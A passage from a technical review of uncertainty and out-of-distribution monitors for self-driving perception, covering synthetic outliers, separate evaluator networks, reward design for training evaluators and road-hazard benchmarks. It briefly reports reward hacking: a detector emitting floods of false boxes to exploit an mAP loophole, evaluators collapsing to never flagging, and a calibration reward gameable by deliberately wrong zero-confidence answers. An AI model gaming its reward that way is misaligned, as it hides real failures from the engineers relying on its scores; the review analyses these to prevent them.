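Another approach gives the system examples of unfamiliar objects. Real examples are expensive to collect, and engineers have to check that none belongs to a known class. *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead creates artificial ones, as lists of features rather than pictures. For each class, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of about 1,000 familiar objects, draws 10,000 random points from it and keeps the least likely one. That point represents an artificial object at the outer edge of, say, the car class.

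VOS then trains the detector to separate real objects from artificial ones by their energy, a single number calculated from the raw class scores:

E = −log[exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_N)]

Unlike softmax, energy keeps the overall level of the scores. For the scores 4, 1 and 0 it is about −4.1, and subtracting 10 from each raises it to about 5.9. (In detectors, VOS also gives each class a learned weight in the sum.) A small added network converts the energy into a probability q that the object is familiar, and training minimises

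L = L_detector + β × [average of −log q over real objects + average of −log(1 − q) over artificial ones]

L_detector is the usual loss for finding and naming objects, and β sets the weight of the new part.

Du and colleagues tested VOS on a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K, using unfamiliar objects from two collections of general photographs. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar detections, VOS missed 44% of the unfamiliar detections from one collection and 36% from the other, while softmax confidence alone missed 81% and 79%. AUROC rose from about 76 and 77 with softmax confidence to 87 and 89 with VOS, and accuracy on familiar objects stayed the same. In a separate test on PASCAL VOC, the artificial outliers worked almost as well as real ones, with an AUROC of 88.7 against 90.2.

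These results are now dated. On the same driving benchmark, PLUM missed 24% and 14% without retraining the detector. Lee and colleagues also cite an analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the familiar and unfamiliar objects came from the same photo collection. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from recognising a different style of photograph.

VOS also teaches the detector only to score objects it has already boxed. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, put the invented objects into the pictures, so that the detector has to find them too. They asked ChatGPT for things that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to paint them into street photographs. Because the generator sometimes painted another car when prompted for a penguin, they used an open-vocabulary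 detector to check that each object had appeared and to draw a tight box around it. They then trained an ordinary detector with one additional class for all the unfamiliar objects.

On a test with real obstacles on roads, this detector found 85.2% of them, while a retrained VOS found 2.9%. However, about half of the new detector's "unfamiliar" detections were false. Du and colleagues had tried adding a class for their artificial features, but it made VOS worse. An additional class seems to work much better when the detector also learns where the unfamiliar objects are.

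### Doing the job with one network

Ilyas and colleagues' detector has an extra class, so it doesn't need an evaluator at run time. Several older methods have the same aim.

An ensemble uses several copies of the primary network, each trained from a different starting point or on different data, and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Yatbaz and colleagues describe a version in which each member has a different part of the dataset held out as "unfamiliar" during training. Five members need roughly five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network by running the same image many times with different random neurons switched off. This also takes extra time, and Li and Košecká found that the uncertain regions in driving scenes were often correctly classified background or the edges between objects.

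Evidential networks need only one run. They output a distribution over possible class probabilities, often a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number for each class. With two classes, the values 1 and 1 give an average of 50–50, and so do 50 and 50. The low values treat every split as equally likely, which suits an unfamiliar object. The high values strongly support an even split, which suits a blurred figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. A softmax score would be 50–50 in both cases. Training has to keep the values low for unfamiliar objects, and a trained network can still give them high values. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) combines a Dirichlet network with an evaluator that predicts the true class probability, and reports better failure prediction on image classification.

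Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, designed a method for cars with little spare computing power. It moves almost all the extra work into training, where three networks learn together. A generator turns random noise into images. A discriminator learns to distinguish these from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. The third network is the object classifier, whose loss has two parts:

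L = CE(real images, correct labels) + KL(output for generated images, equal probabilities)

The cross-entropy (CE) penalises wrong labels on real images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the output for a generated image is from an even split, such as one third each for three classes. The generator's loss includes the same KL term, which pushes it to produce images near the border between classes.

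After training, engineers discard the generator and discriminator and record the average and spread of the raw scores for each class. In the car, the software compares a new object's scores with the recorded values for its most likely class. One comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It needs only a few multiplications, so Nitsch and colleagues can fairly describe the added computation as zero. The dropout method they compared it with ran the network 100 times per object.

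Cosine similarity was among the best measures in all the experiments, but the test was fairly easy because the familiar objects were crops from driving datasets and the unfamiliar ones were general photographs. The classifier also received objects that were already cut out, so the experiments didn't test how well a detector would find them.

### What a separate network gains and costs

Engineers can add a separate evaluator without changing the primary network. ConfidNet leaves that network's labels unchanged, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' detector lost about 1.6 points of average precision on familiar objects when it learned the additional class. The evaluator can also learn from the failures that matter most and use different data or sensors from the primary network.

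*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes an evaluator that compares features from a YOLOv8 detector with features from DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabeled images. Small networks convert each set of features into 64 numbers, and the evaluator calculates the cosine similarity between the two sets. During training, an image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it. A cross-entropy loss raises the similarity for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones. Because the evaluator judges the whole image, it can flag a person for whom the detector drew no box.

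YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in ordinary test photographs, and 84.5% in the photographs that the evaluator accepted at a false alarm rate of 5%. An evaluator that used only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so the combination clearly helped. The benefit was much smaller on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, where the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. A simple distance method that used only the detector's features reached 32.8% on those images.

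Running DINO as well as YOLOv8 adds a lot of computation. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay, but suggest checking only every few frames to save time. A car at 40 miles per hour travels almost two metres in a tenth of a second, so skipping frames also carries a risk. Yatbaz and colleagues found that few studies reported computing requirements and that the field had no standard for them.

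A separate evaluator also adds maintenance. If it learned from one version of the primary network, updating that network may change both the features the evaluator receives and the mistakes it should predict. Engineers then have to test the evaluator again and probably retrain it.

### When both networks fail together

Suppose a car encounters 1,000 unfamiliar objects. The primary network mislabels 400 of them, and the evaluator fails to flag 100 of the 1,000. If the two kinds of error are independent, the evaluator fails to flag 10% of the mislabelled objects, the same rate as for the rest. The planner then receives 40 objects, or 4% of the total, with a wrong label and no flag.

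But all 100 of the evaluator's misses could fall on mislabelled objects. In that case 100 objects, or 10% of the total, reach the planner in this state. The general formula is

P(mislabelled and unflagged) = P(mislabelled) × P(unflagged | mislabelled)

The last factor is 10% in the first case and 25% in the second. The evaluator's overall miss rate is 10% in both, so we can't judge how much protection the car has from that rate alone.

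Several common design choices push the result towards 10%. Two networks trained on the same images have the same gaps. If those images include no one in a carnival costume, a costume that misleads one network may well mislead the other. An ensemble has this problem too, because its members can give the same wrong answer.

Shared features can more directly cause the evaluator to miss the primary network's errors. If the primary network gives a fox the same features as a dog, it will confidently label the fox a dog, and an evaluator that measures distance in those features will not flag the fox as unfamiliar. In an example from Lee and colleagues, their detector labels a zebra a horse, and PLUM accepts the label.

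Networks that share a sensor can also fail together, since glare that hides a pedestrian from the camera hides her from every network that uses it. Small, distant or half-hidden objects give any network little information, so even separately built networks tend to make errors on the same ones.

Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the evaluator different inputs or training from the primary network. The evaluator can use lidar or radar while the primary network uses the camera, or it can have a backbone trained on other data. It can also use features from before the layers that specialise in the known classes. Engineers can train it on cases that the primary network got wrong, so that training concentrates on the 400 mislabelled objects. They can do this with a supervised loss or with rewards that heavily penalise unflagged errors.

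Zimmermann and colleagues also tried to make their system flag an image by default when it is unfamiliar to both models. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, so their similarity is near 0, far below the 0.843 that an image needs to pass. This precaution is sensible if unfamiliar images produce unrelated features, but the modest gains on cartoons and sketches suggest that they often don't, or that the evaluator accepts many of them anyway.

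The most reliable way to measure the overlap is to run both networks on the same unfamiliar objects and count how many the first mislabels and the second fails to flag, instead of multiplying their separate error rates. Developers need a fairly large test to do this. With 100 objects, the two cases above would produce only 4 and 10 joint failures, and chance alone typically shifts such counts by two or three.

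## How can rewards train the second network?

A supervised evaluator such as ConfidNet learns to match targets that engineers worked out in advance. An evaluator trained by reinforcement learning instead either accepts or flags each output of the primary network and learns from the rewards for those actions.

### The evaluator as a policy

The evaluator's input, called the observation, might contain the backbone features inside a box, the class scores and the box's size. From these the policy computes π, its probability of flagging. During training, the software picks the action at random according to π, so the evaluator tries both actions. A table then determines the reward:

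| Action | Primary output is right | Primary output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | −M (a miss) |
| Flag | −F (a false alarm) | 0 |

Engineers choose the penalties M and F. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a finished driving monitor similarly, penalising it for failing to detect a perception error and treating needless interventions as a loss of availability. Reinforcement learning would use such scores during training.

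One round of training has four steps:

1. The frozen primary network processes a labelled example.
2. The evaluator receives the observation and computes π, and the software draws an action.
3. The software compares the primary output with the correct label and looks up the reward r.
4. It adjusts the evaluator's weights to make the action more likely if the reward was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse.

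The fourth step is a policy-gradient update. Suppose the evaluator's last layer produces a raw score z, which a standard function converts into π. The update then pushes z by

change in z = η × (r − b) × (a − π)

Here a is 1 for a flag and 0 for an acceptance, η is a small step size, and b is a baseline that estimates the usual reward to make the updates less noisy.

For example, if M = 99, F = 1 and b = 0, an evaluator that flags a certain kind of output with probability 0.1 receives a reward of −99 when it accepts a wrong output of that kind. This raises z by 9.9 times the step size, which makes a flag more likely next time. If it flags a correct output, the reward is −1 and z falls by 0.9 times the step size.

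### The best threshold

Suppose an output has probability p of being wrong. Accepting it earns −pM on average, and flagging it earns −(1 − p)F. Flagging is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the penalty is F = 1 for flagging a correct output and M = 99 for accepting a wrong one. The evaluator should then flag any output with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. At a 2% chance, the average penalty is 1.98 for accepting the output and 0.98 for flagging it, so the evaluator should flag it. At 0.5%, the average penalties are about 0.50 and 1.00, so it should accept. Only the ratio of the two penalties affects the threshold.

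To follow this rule, the evaluator has to distinguish outputs with a 0.5% chance of being wrong from those with a 2% chance. Even a perfect policy will produce many false alarms, because among outputs with a 2% chance of being wrong, 49 flags in 50 are false.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the same rule for language models. It gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. To maximise this reward, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 99 this is 99%, which corresponds to the 1% threshold above.

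In one experiment, a small model trained on logic puzzles without a penalty for wrong answers almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model learned to abstain selectively, on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

The right penalty for a car changes with the situation, but a policy trained with one penalty keeps the threshold it learned from that penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single mathematics model with the penalty stated in its prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points as the penalty changed, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

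### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Alternatively, the evaluator can output a probability q that the primary network is wrong, and the planner can apply a threshold that suits the driving situation. Engineers can train the evaluator with the reward −(q − y)², where y is 1 if the primary network's output is wrong and 0 if it is right. This reward is the negative of the Brier score, which was originally developed for weather forecasts.

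If the true probability is p, the average reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when q = p. The evaluator's average reward is therefore highest when it outputs the true probability. If p is 0.3, the average reward is −0.21 for an output of 0.3, −0.30 for an output of 0, and −0.70 for an output of 1.

This reward is weakest at the low probabilities that matter most for driving. If the true probability is 2%, an evaluator that gives 0% loses an average of only 0.0004 in reward, yet with a 1% threshold the output is accepted instead of flagged. A logarithmic reward, log q for a wrong output and log(1 − q) for a right one, is also highest on average when q is the true probability, but it penalises a near-zero q much more heavily when the output is wrong.

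Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied the Brier reward to language models that give both an answer and a confidence in it. With a reward for calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. They therefore added 1 for each correct answer, and proved that the combined reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right, with its true probability as the confidence. The proof doesn't hold for the logarithmic reward, whose penalties have no limit. Neither problem affects a separate evaluator, because it can't change the primary network's output. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

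Damani and colleagues also compared their method with a supervised second network. They used their calibration reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, some with the relevant passages removed. They then trained a model of the same size by ordinary reinforcement learning, and a separate classifier to predict whether its answers were right. On new questions of the same type, the calibration reward gave an AUROC of 0.69 and a calibration error of 0.03, against 0.66 and 0.07 for the classifier. On six other sets of questions, the AUROC was 0.68 against 0.58, and the calibration error was 0.21 against 0.24. When they trained on mathematics instead, the classifier did better on similar problems, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for the calibration reward.

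The reward may not explain the calibrated model's advantage on unfamiliar questions, because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that analysis, its average Brier score on the six other sets worsened from 0.21 to 0.26, almost the same as the classifier's 0.27, and its calibration error rose to 0.26, slightly worse than the classifier's. An evaluator in a moving car has a fraction of a second per image, which leaves little time for written analysis.

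### When supervised learning is better

Reinforcement learning has no clear advantage if engineers have the correct label for every training example and each decision is complete in one step. They can use the label to work out the reward for both actions, including the one the evaluator didn't take. The average reward is −(1 − π)M for a wrong output and −πF for a right one, and engineers can directly calculate how to adjust the weights to improve these averages. This is cost-sensitive classification, a supervised task in which some mistakes carry larger penalties than others.

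In the earlier example, with π = 0.1 and a wrong output, the policy-gradient update was 9.9 after an acceptance and 0 after a flag. The network accepts 90% of the time, so the average update is 8.91. A supervised system can apply 8.91 every time, while the reinforcement learner reaches the same average with added noise. In the same example, nine in ten updates for right outputs are zero.

Supervised learning can also use a loss that gives a larger push when the evaluator almost never flags. In both methods above, the average push is proportional to π(1 − π), which is tiny in that case. With π = 0.001, a wrong output produces an average push of only about 0.1. If engineers set the weights to 99 for errors and 1 for correct outputs, a weighted cross-entropy loss like the one used to train ViLU produces a push of about 99 and leads to the same 1% threshold.

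The Brier reward also has a direct supervised equivalent, which is ordinary regression that minimises (q − y)² on labelled examples. Damani and colleagues trained one of their comparison classifiers this way.

### What reinforcement learning can add

Reinforcement learning is useful when software can score a network's output but can't calculate how a small change to the network would alter the score. This is common with measures that count whole objects. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) first trained a detector on labelled boxes, then trained it further using such a measure as the reward. For each image, the detector produced two sets of boxes. The software rewarded each set for the objects it found, subtracted 0.3 for every duplicate box, and used one set's reward as the baseline for the other.

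This raised average recall, the share of objects found, from 54.4% to 68.4%. A version that also learned a confidence for each box raised mean average precision from 39.2 to 54.3, compared with 47.1 for a similar detector of the same size that relied on hand-designed training tricks. These gains are large, but Pinto and colleagues trained the confidences with a supervised loss rather than a reward. Confidence is the part of their detector most like an evaluator, so the experiment is better evidence that rewards can train a network to find objects than that they can train one to judge them.

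Rewards may also help a model handle new tasks. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes, using either supervised examples or rewards for accurate boxes. The training phrases described appearance and position, while a harder test required general knowledge, such as recognising which player is the goalkeeper. The original model scored 56.5% on this test, compared with 54.8% after supervised training and 63.1% after reward training. This is evidence that reward training generalises better to new descriptions, but not that it helps a model flag unfamiliar objects.

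For driving, the best argument for reinforcement learning is that decisions affect one another over time. Suppose the evaluator estimates a 5% chance that a distant object is mislabelled. Under the one-step rule, it would flag the object immediately. But if the car can wait one second for a closer view and still brake in time, accepting the output for now may be better. The harm from a miss depends on what the evaluator can still do afterwards, which the label for a single image doesn't record.

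Reinforcement learning handles such cases by maximising the return, the total of current and future rewards:

r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

A flag can also change the images the car records afterward. If the car slows down, it approaches the object differently and has more time to observe it. Recordings from drives without a flag don't contain those images, but a simulator can run the scene twice, once with a flag and once without. On a real road, engineers see only one outcome, so if the car slows and nothing happens, they may not know whether the flag prevented a crash or was unnecessary.

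### Always flagging or never flagging

An evaluator can earn a tolerable reward without learning to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. Suppose one primary output in 1,000 is wrong, and the penalties are still 99 for a missed error and 1 for a false alarm. The average penalty per output is 0.099 for never flagging and 0.999 for always flagging. An evaluator with a 20% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate averages about 0.070, only a little less than never flagging. If its false alarm rate rises to 10%, the average penalty is about 0.120, and by this measure the car would do better without it.

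An untrained evaluator is likely to be worse than that, so the quickest way to improve its reward is to stop flagging. It then rarely flags anything, and the small updates described above make this habit slow to correct. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, the incentive is reversed, because always flagging gives an average penalty of 0.95, compared with 4.95 for never flagging.

Mohamadi and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when they set the penalty to 20 and their model abstained on every puzzle. Training had failed to find a better policy, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned an average reward of 0.559 under a penalty of 20, while constant abstention earns zero. The model trained with a penalty of 10 also abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point in training, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

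The penalty of 99 in the driving example is almost five times the one that caused the collapse, so the penalty that suits the finished evaluator may be too high at the start of training. Engineers could begin with a lower miss penalty and raise it gradually, or first train the evaluator with a supervised loss. Pinto and colleagues start from a trained model because they expect reinforcement learning from scratch to fail on their tasks, which have too many possible outputs and too few rewards. An evaluator has only two actions, but it has the same shortage of informative rewards.

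### Setting the price of an error

The threshold is correct only if the penalties match the relative harm of misses and false alarms. If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1%. An evaluator trained with a miss penalty only 99 times the false-alarm penalty will learn a threshold of 1% instead, so it will accept many outputs that it should flag.

It also matters whether the reward scores each image separately or the whole time an object is in view. A familiar object in view for five seconds, at ten images per second, requires 50 decisions. With a 5% false alarm rate per image and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Errors in neighbouring images are usually related, so the real figure would be lower. But if the car brakes at the first flag, a reward that scores each image separately still misjudges the harm from false alarms.

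Misses also vary in severity. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes work by Dreossi and colleagues in which a detector's errors endangered a car only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. Suppose the penalty for a miss increases with the square of the speed and is 99 at 40 miles per hour. At 10 miles per hour, the penalty falls to about 6, and the best threshold rises from 1% to about 14%.

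A Zoox patent granted in July 2024 (12,037,013) takes a related approach. According to its abstract, listed in Justia's *Patents Assigned to Zoox, Inc*, the reward for a vehicle's performance in a scenario depends partly on an impact severity metric, which can take into account the velocity, angle and area of the impact. The abstract describes training a "machine-learned component" of the vehicle and doesn't mention an evaluator, but the same metric could set a different M for each miss. It would not capture a mislabelled object that the car happened to avoid.

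Leaving an error out of the reward can be worse than penalizing it by the wrong amount. Shen and colleagues trained a model to find objects from a list of names, initially using mean average precision as the reward. The standard software for this measure ignores any category that doesn't appear in the image, so the model could name everything on the list without losing any reward. It learned to produce long lists of false and duplicate boxes. On a test that counted those boxes as errors, its score fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8 after. Shen and colleagues then reduced the reward whenever the model produced more boxes than there were labelled objects, and the score rose to 21.1.

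An evaluator could learn to exploit a similar loophole. If its reward covers only boxes that match a labelled object, flagging any other box carries no penalty, so the evaluator may flag them all.

### Rare objects

Suppose a car meets one unfamiliar object in every 100,000 episodes, where an episode is a short stretch of driving. In a million episodes, the evaluator then has only ten cases from which to learn about unfamiliar objects. If one in ten of those cases ends in a collision, only one case is informative under a reward that depends on collisions.

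Developers can show rare cases more often during training. The method in the Zoox patent assigns each scenario a probability and varies it as the vehicle's performance changes, so that training can focus on the most useful scenarios. This uses computing time much better, but it also changes the probabilities that the evaluator learns.

If unfamiliar objects are more common in training than on the road, the evaluator can overestimate their probability. Suppose half of the training episodes contain an unfamiliar object, compared with one in 100,000 on the road. For an image that is equally likely with or without an unfamiliar object, the evaluator may learn to output a probability of 50%, although the true probability on the road is about one in 100,000. For the true probability to reach 1%, the image has to be about 1,000 times as likely with an unfamiliar object as without one, and the evaluator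 would then output 99.9%. Engineers can correct for the difference if they know how rare unfamiliar objects are on the road, but that rate is hard to measure.

### Who knows that the object was unfamiliar?

The most serious objection to training an evaluator with rewards is that assigning the reward requires already knowing whether the primary output was wrong. If nobody labelled the mattress, or an annotator labelled it a car, the table rewards the evaluator for accepting the mistake.

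Engineers can create unfamiliar objects for training the evaluator by hiding familiar ones from the primary network. For example, they can remove all images with cyclists from the primary network's training data and use them to train the evaluator. They have to remove whole images, because a detector that sees cyclists without labels may learn to treat them as background. This gives reliable rewards, but only for kinds of object that people have already labelled. An evaluator that learns to flag cyclists, or several hidden classes in turn, may still fail to flag a mattress. Because hidden classes come with labels, engineers can also use them for supervised learning just as well as for reinforcement learning.

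Simulation offers a second source of answers, because the simulator's own records identify every object. A patent held by Motional, Fu, Pendleton and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to identify safety-critical scenarios for an autonomous vehicle*, describes a way to find difficult cases. It trains a simulated road user, such as a jaywalker, by reinforcement learning:

1. A neural network receives the positions, speeds and headings of the car and the jaywalker.
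2. It chooses the jaywalker's next action. This can be a normal movement or a "perception degradation" action, which makes the car's perception system miss the jaywalker, assign the wrong class, or misjudge position, size or heading.
3. The simulator moves both of them and measures the new distance.
4. The network receives a higher reward if the distance has fallen, and training adjusts its weights.

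If the distance falls below a set limit, the system can save the scenario as a test for the car's driving software. The patent also describes extra rewards for getting closer than in any earlier run and for trying actions unlike previous ones. Another version lowers the reward for later perception errors each time the network uses one. Without that reduction, the network might make the jaywalker invisible all the time.

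This search could supply an evaluator with many labelled perception errors that matter for safety. But simulated errors may look different from real ones. If the software only deletes the jaywalker from the list of detected objects, the camera image and the primary network's features still show a clearly visible person. An evaluator could learn to recognize the sudden disappearance from the list, but not the visual conditions that make a real network miss someone.

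*Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) uses recorded drives to make test scenes more realistic. One of its learning systems edits the perception conditions in a scene. Another tries to recreate an anomaly that a real vehicle encountered, and it receives a higher reward when the result resembles the anomaly and agrees with the vehicle's records.

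Even with a realistic simulator, an evaluator may learn to recognise artificial textures instead of unfamiliar objects, especially if the unfamiliar objects are the only artificial ones in its training images. In an older filing on reinforcement learning, described by The Daily Upside, Amazon attempts to narrow the gap between simulation and reality for driving agents.

A third approach is to penalise collisions, which doesn't require anyone to name the object. *RAD* (2025) trains a driving policy in 3D scenes reconstructed from real drives. For moving objects, it detects a collision when the car's box overlaps an annotated box. For static obstacles, it checks whether the car overlaps the reconstructed shape. Hitting an unlabelled mattress could therefore lead to a penalty, as long as the reconstruction included the mattress. RAD also penalises the car for straying from an expert's path or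 heading.

A collision doesn't show what went wrong, however. The primary network may have labelled everything correctly before the planner made a mistake. The network may also mislabel an object that was never in the car's path, and the evaluator then receives no penalty for accepting the error. These effects average out over enough episodes, but unfamiliar objects are so rare that this takes a very large number of them. Of the three replies, the one that uses collisions makes the best case for reinforcement learning, because the reward arrives late and depends on what the car did after the flag.

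### Reward-trained detectors so far

A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that used rewards to train a monitor for a car's camera or lidar perception. The closest studies address other problems. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) trains a system, with feedback from experts, to choose the most suitable existing anomaly detector for each stream of vehicle measurements. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from examples of driving to find abnormal driving.

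Most work that combines reinforcement learning with out-of-distribution detection aims to protect a system that learned from rewards, rather than to train the detector with rewards. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for protecting such systems, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also discusses reinforcement learning as part of the system being protected.

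The closest experiment is older and uses tables of numbers instead of images. Pang, van den Hengel and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Deep Supervised Anomaly Detection*, trained a detector called DPLAN with a few labelled anomalies and a large amount of unlabelled data, most of it normal. Its two actions are to call a case normal or anomalous. It receives a reward of 1 for flagging a labelled anomaly, 0 for accepting an unlabelled case, and −1 for missing a labelled anomaly or flagging an unlabelled case.

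The rewards in this table reproduce the labelling problem, because flagging a real but unlabelled anomaly loses a point. DPLAN adds a bonus between 0 and 1 for unusual cases. A separate method calculates the bonus by measuring how easily random splits of the data isolate a case. But the bonus is the same whichever action DPLAN takes, so it doesn't remove the immediate incentive to accept an unlabelled anomaly.

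The bonus can influence DPLAN only through the choice of the next training case. Half of the time, that case is a labelled anomaly. Otherwise, the software draws 1,000 unlabelled cases and picks the one most similar to the current case after a flag, or the least similar after an acceptance. Flagging an unusual case can therefore lead to more unusual cases and more bonuses. Pang and colleagues created this link between actions and later observations because their data had no natural sequence, whereas in a car the link would come from driving.

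The researchers built 13 test sets from data on network attacks, thyroid disease, human movement and forest cover. Each training set included 60 labelled anomalies of one kind, while the test data also contained one to six other kinds. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and low for random guessing when anomalies are rare. DPLAN, which uses reinforcement learning, averaged 0.690. DevNet, which learns from the same labelled anomalies without reinforcement learning, averaged 0.641, and the two methods that used no labels averaged about 0.35.

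DPLAN performs modestly better than DevNet, and its reward for novelty seems to explain little of the difference. Removing the novelty reward lowered the average only from 0.690 to 0.686. When Pang and colleagues also replaced DPLAN's method of selecting training cases with random selection, the average fell to 0.469. The loss was concentrated in the data that didn't involve network attacks, where the average fell from 0.71 to 0.23. Frequent training on labelled anomalies probably matters more than the novelty reward, and a supervised system can be trained that way too.

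Each of DPLAN's inputs contained 21 to 561 numbers, and its standard version had one hidden layer of 20 units. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and an evaluator must also handle the primary network's mistakes. The reported averages combine results for the known kind of anomaly and the unknown kinds, so they don't show how much of DPLAN's gain came from anomalies unlike any it was trained on.

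## How often do monitors catch objects they have never seen?

We found no published test of a reward-trained evaluator on road scenes, so the evidence comes from monitors trained with supervised losses or built from statistics of familiar data.

The limits of those monitors are more likely than their scores to apply to an evaluator trained by reinforcement learning. For example, if the primary network gives unfamiliar objects the same features as familiar ones (feature collapse), an evaluator that reads only those features can't tell them apart, however it was trained. The scores depend on the backbone, the training images and the threshold, and training with rewards would change at least the threshold.

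### Making an object unfamiliar

The easiest way to test a monitor is to withhold classes that people have already labelled. Two papers on lidar, *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), treat the "other-structure" and "other-object" categories in a standard set of street scans as unfamiliar. This works only if the withheld classes are absent from training. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class the model had trained on. Correcting that error raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911.

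Pasting objects into ordinary scenes gives exact labels without manual annotation. *Fishyscapes* (2019) does this with photographs from Cityscapes, a widely used set of city street scenes. However, a monitor may learn to detect the pasting itself. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that training on objects from other photo collections teaches a monitor to look for foreign textures, so it misses a bin or traffic cone standing in the driving lane. They made their own training images by moving objects that already belonged to the street, such as bins, onto the road.

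Tests with real hazards are the most convincing but take the most work. The second part of Fishyscapes is based on Lost & Found, a dataset of small hazards that researchers placed on roads and recorded with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. SegmentMeIfYouCan, the other main benchmark, has an Anomaly Track of 100 test photographs from the web, with something unusual anywhere in view, and an Obstacle Track of a few hundred photographs of objects placed on roads. Some of the hazards in Lost & Found belong to known classes, so *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a review by Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), uses a version called NoKnown that leaves them out.

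### A different dataset as a stand-in

Some researchers test monitors on datasets from other places instead of on unfamiliar objects. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used three networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel in an image. They ran the networks on new Cityscapes images and on three other datasets: KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, A2D2 from south-eastern Germany, and BDD100K from the United States and Israel. For each class, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the network's outputs for up to a million correctly labelled training pixels. The monitor then rejected any pixel whose Mahalanobis distance from its predicted class was too large.

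The AUROC, which here seems to measure how well the distance separates correct pixels from wrong ones, was 0.88 to 0.89 on the new Cityscapes images. It fell to between 0.72 and 0.80 on KITTI-360, 0.61 to 0.69 on A2D2, and 0.54 to 0.73 on BDD100K.

Henriksson and colleagues also set a hypothetical safety requirement. After rejection, the risk (one minus the overlap between predicted and true regions) should be at most 15%, and at least half of the pixels should remain. All three networks met this requirement on the new Cityscapes images, keeping more than 98% of the pixels. Within the 15% risk limit, they kept between 46% and 98% on KITTI-360. On A2D2, the best network kept 43% and the other two kept less than 1%. No network kept even 1% on BDD100K, where the best one could keep half of its pixels only at a risk of about 29%.

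Henriksson and colleagues conclude that rejecting pixels can drastically reduce risk on unseen datasets, but it also reduces coverage. On BDD100K, it means rejecting practically the whole image. For one network, a stricter threshold increased the risk on several datasets because the monitor rejected correctly classified pixels. These are best-case figures, since the researchers chose thresholds from the range of distances within each image, which they say a car could not do while driving.

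The experiment is weak evidence about unfamiliar objects because it scores the same 19 classes, including cars and pedestrians, on every dataset. Only the city, the camera and the annotators change. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, so some of the "errors" are probably disagreements between annotators, and some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead. The result matters to a company moving its cars to a new city, but a monitor could flag every BDD100K image as unlike its training data and still accept a mattress as a car.

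### The current standing on road photographs

Monitors do much better on the benchmarks with real unfamiliar objects. Most of these monitors score each pixel, and anomalous pixels count as positives. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that a monitor flags when its threshold catches 95% of anomalous ones. Average precision (AP) works as it does for detectors, but counts pixels instead of boxes.

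The table gives results that Mu and colleagues compiled in July 2026, with AP first and FPR95 second.

| Monitor | Anomaly Track | Obstacle Track | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5% | 90.6 / 0.07% | 77.8 / 11.6% |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0% | 93.2 / 0.2% | 74.8 / 2.7% |
| RbA | 90.9 / 11.6% | 91.8 / 0.5% | 70.8 / 6.3% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 / 14.6% | 93.3 / 0.2% | 46.0 / 4.4% |
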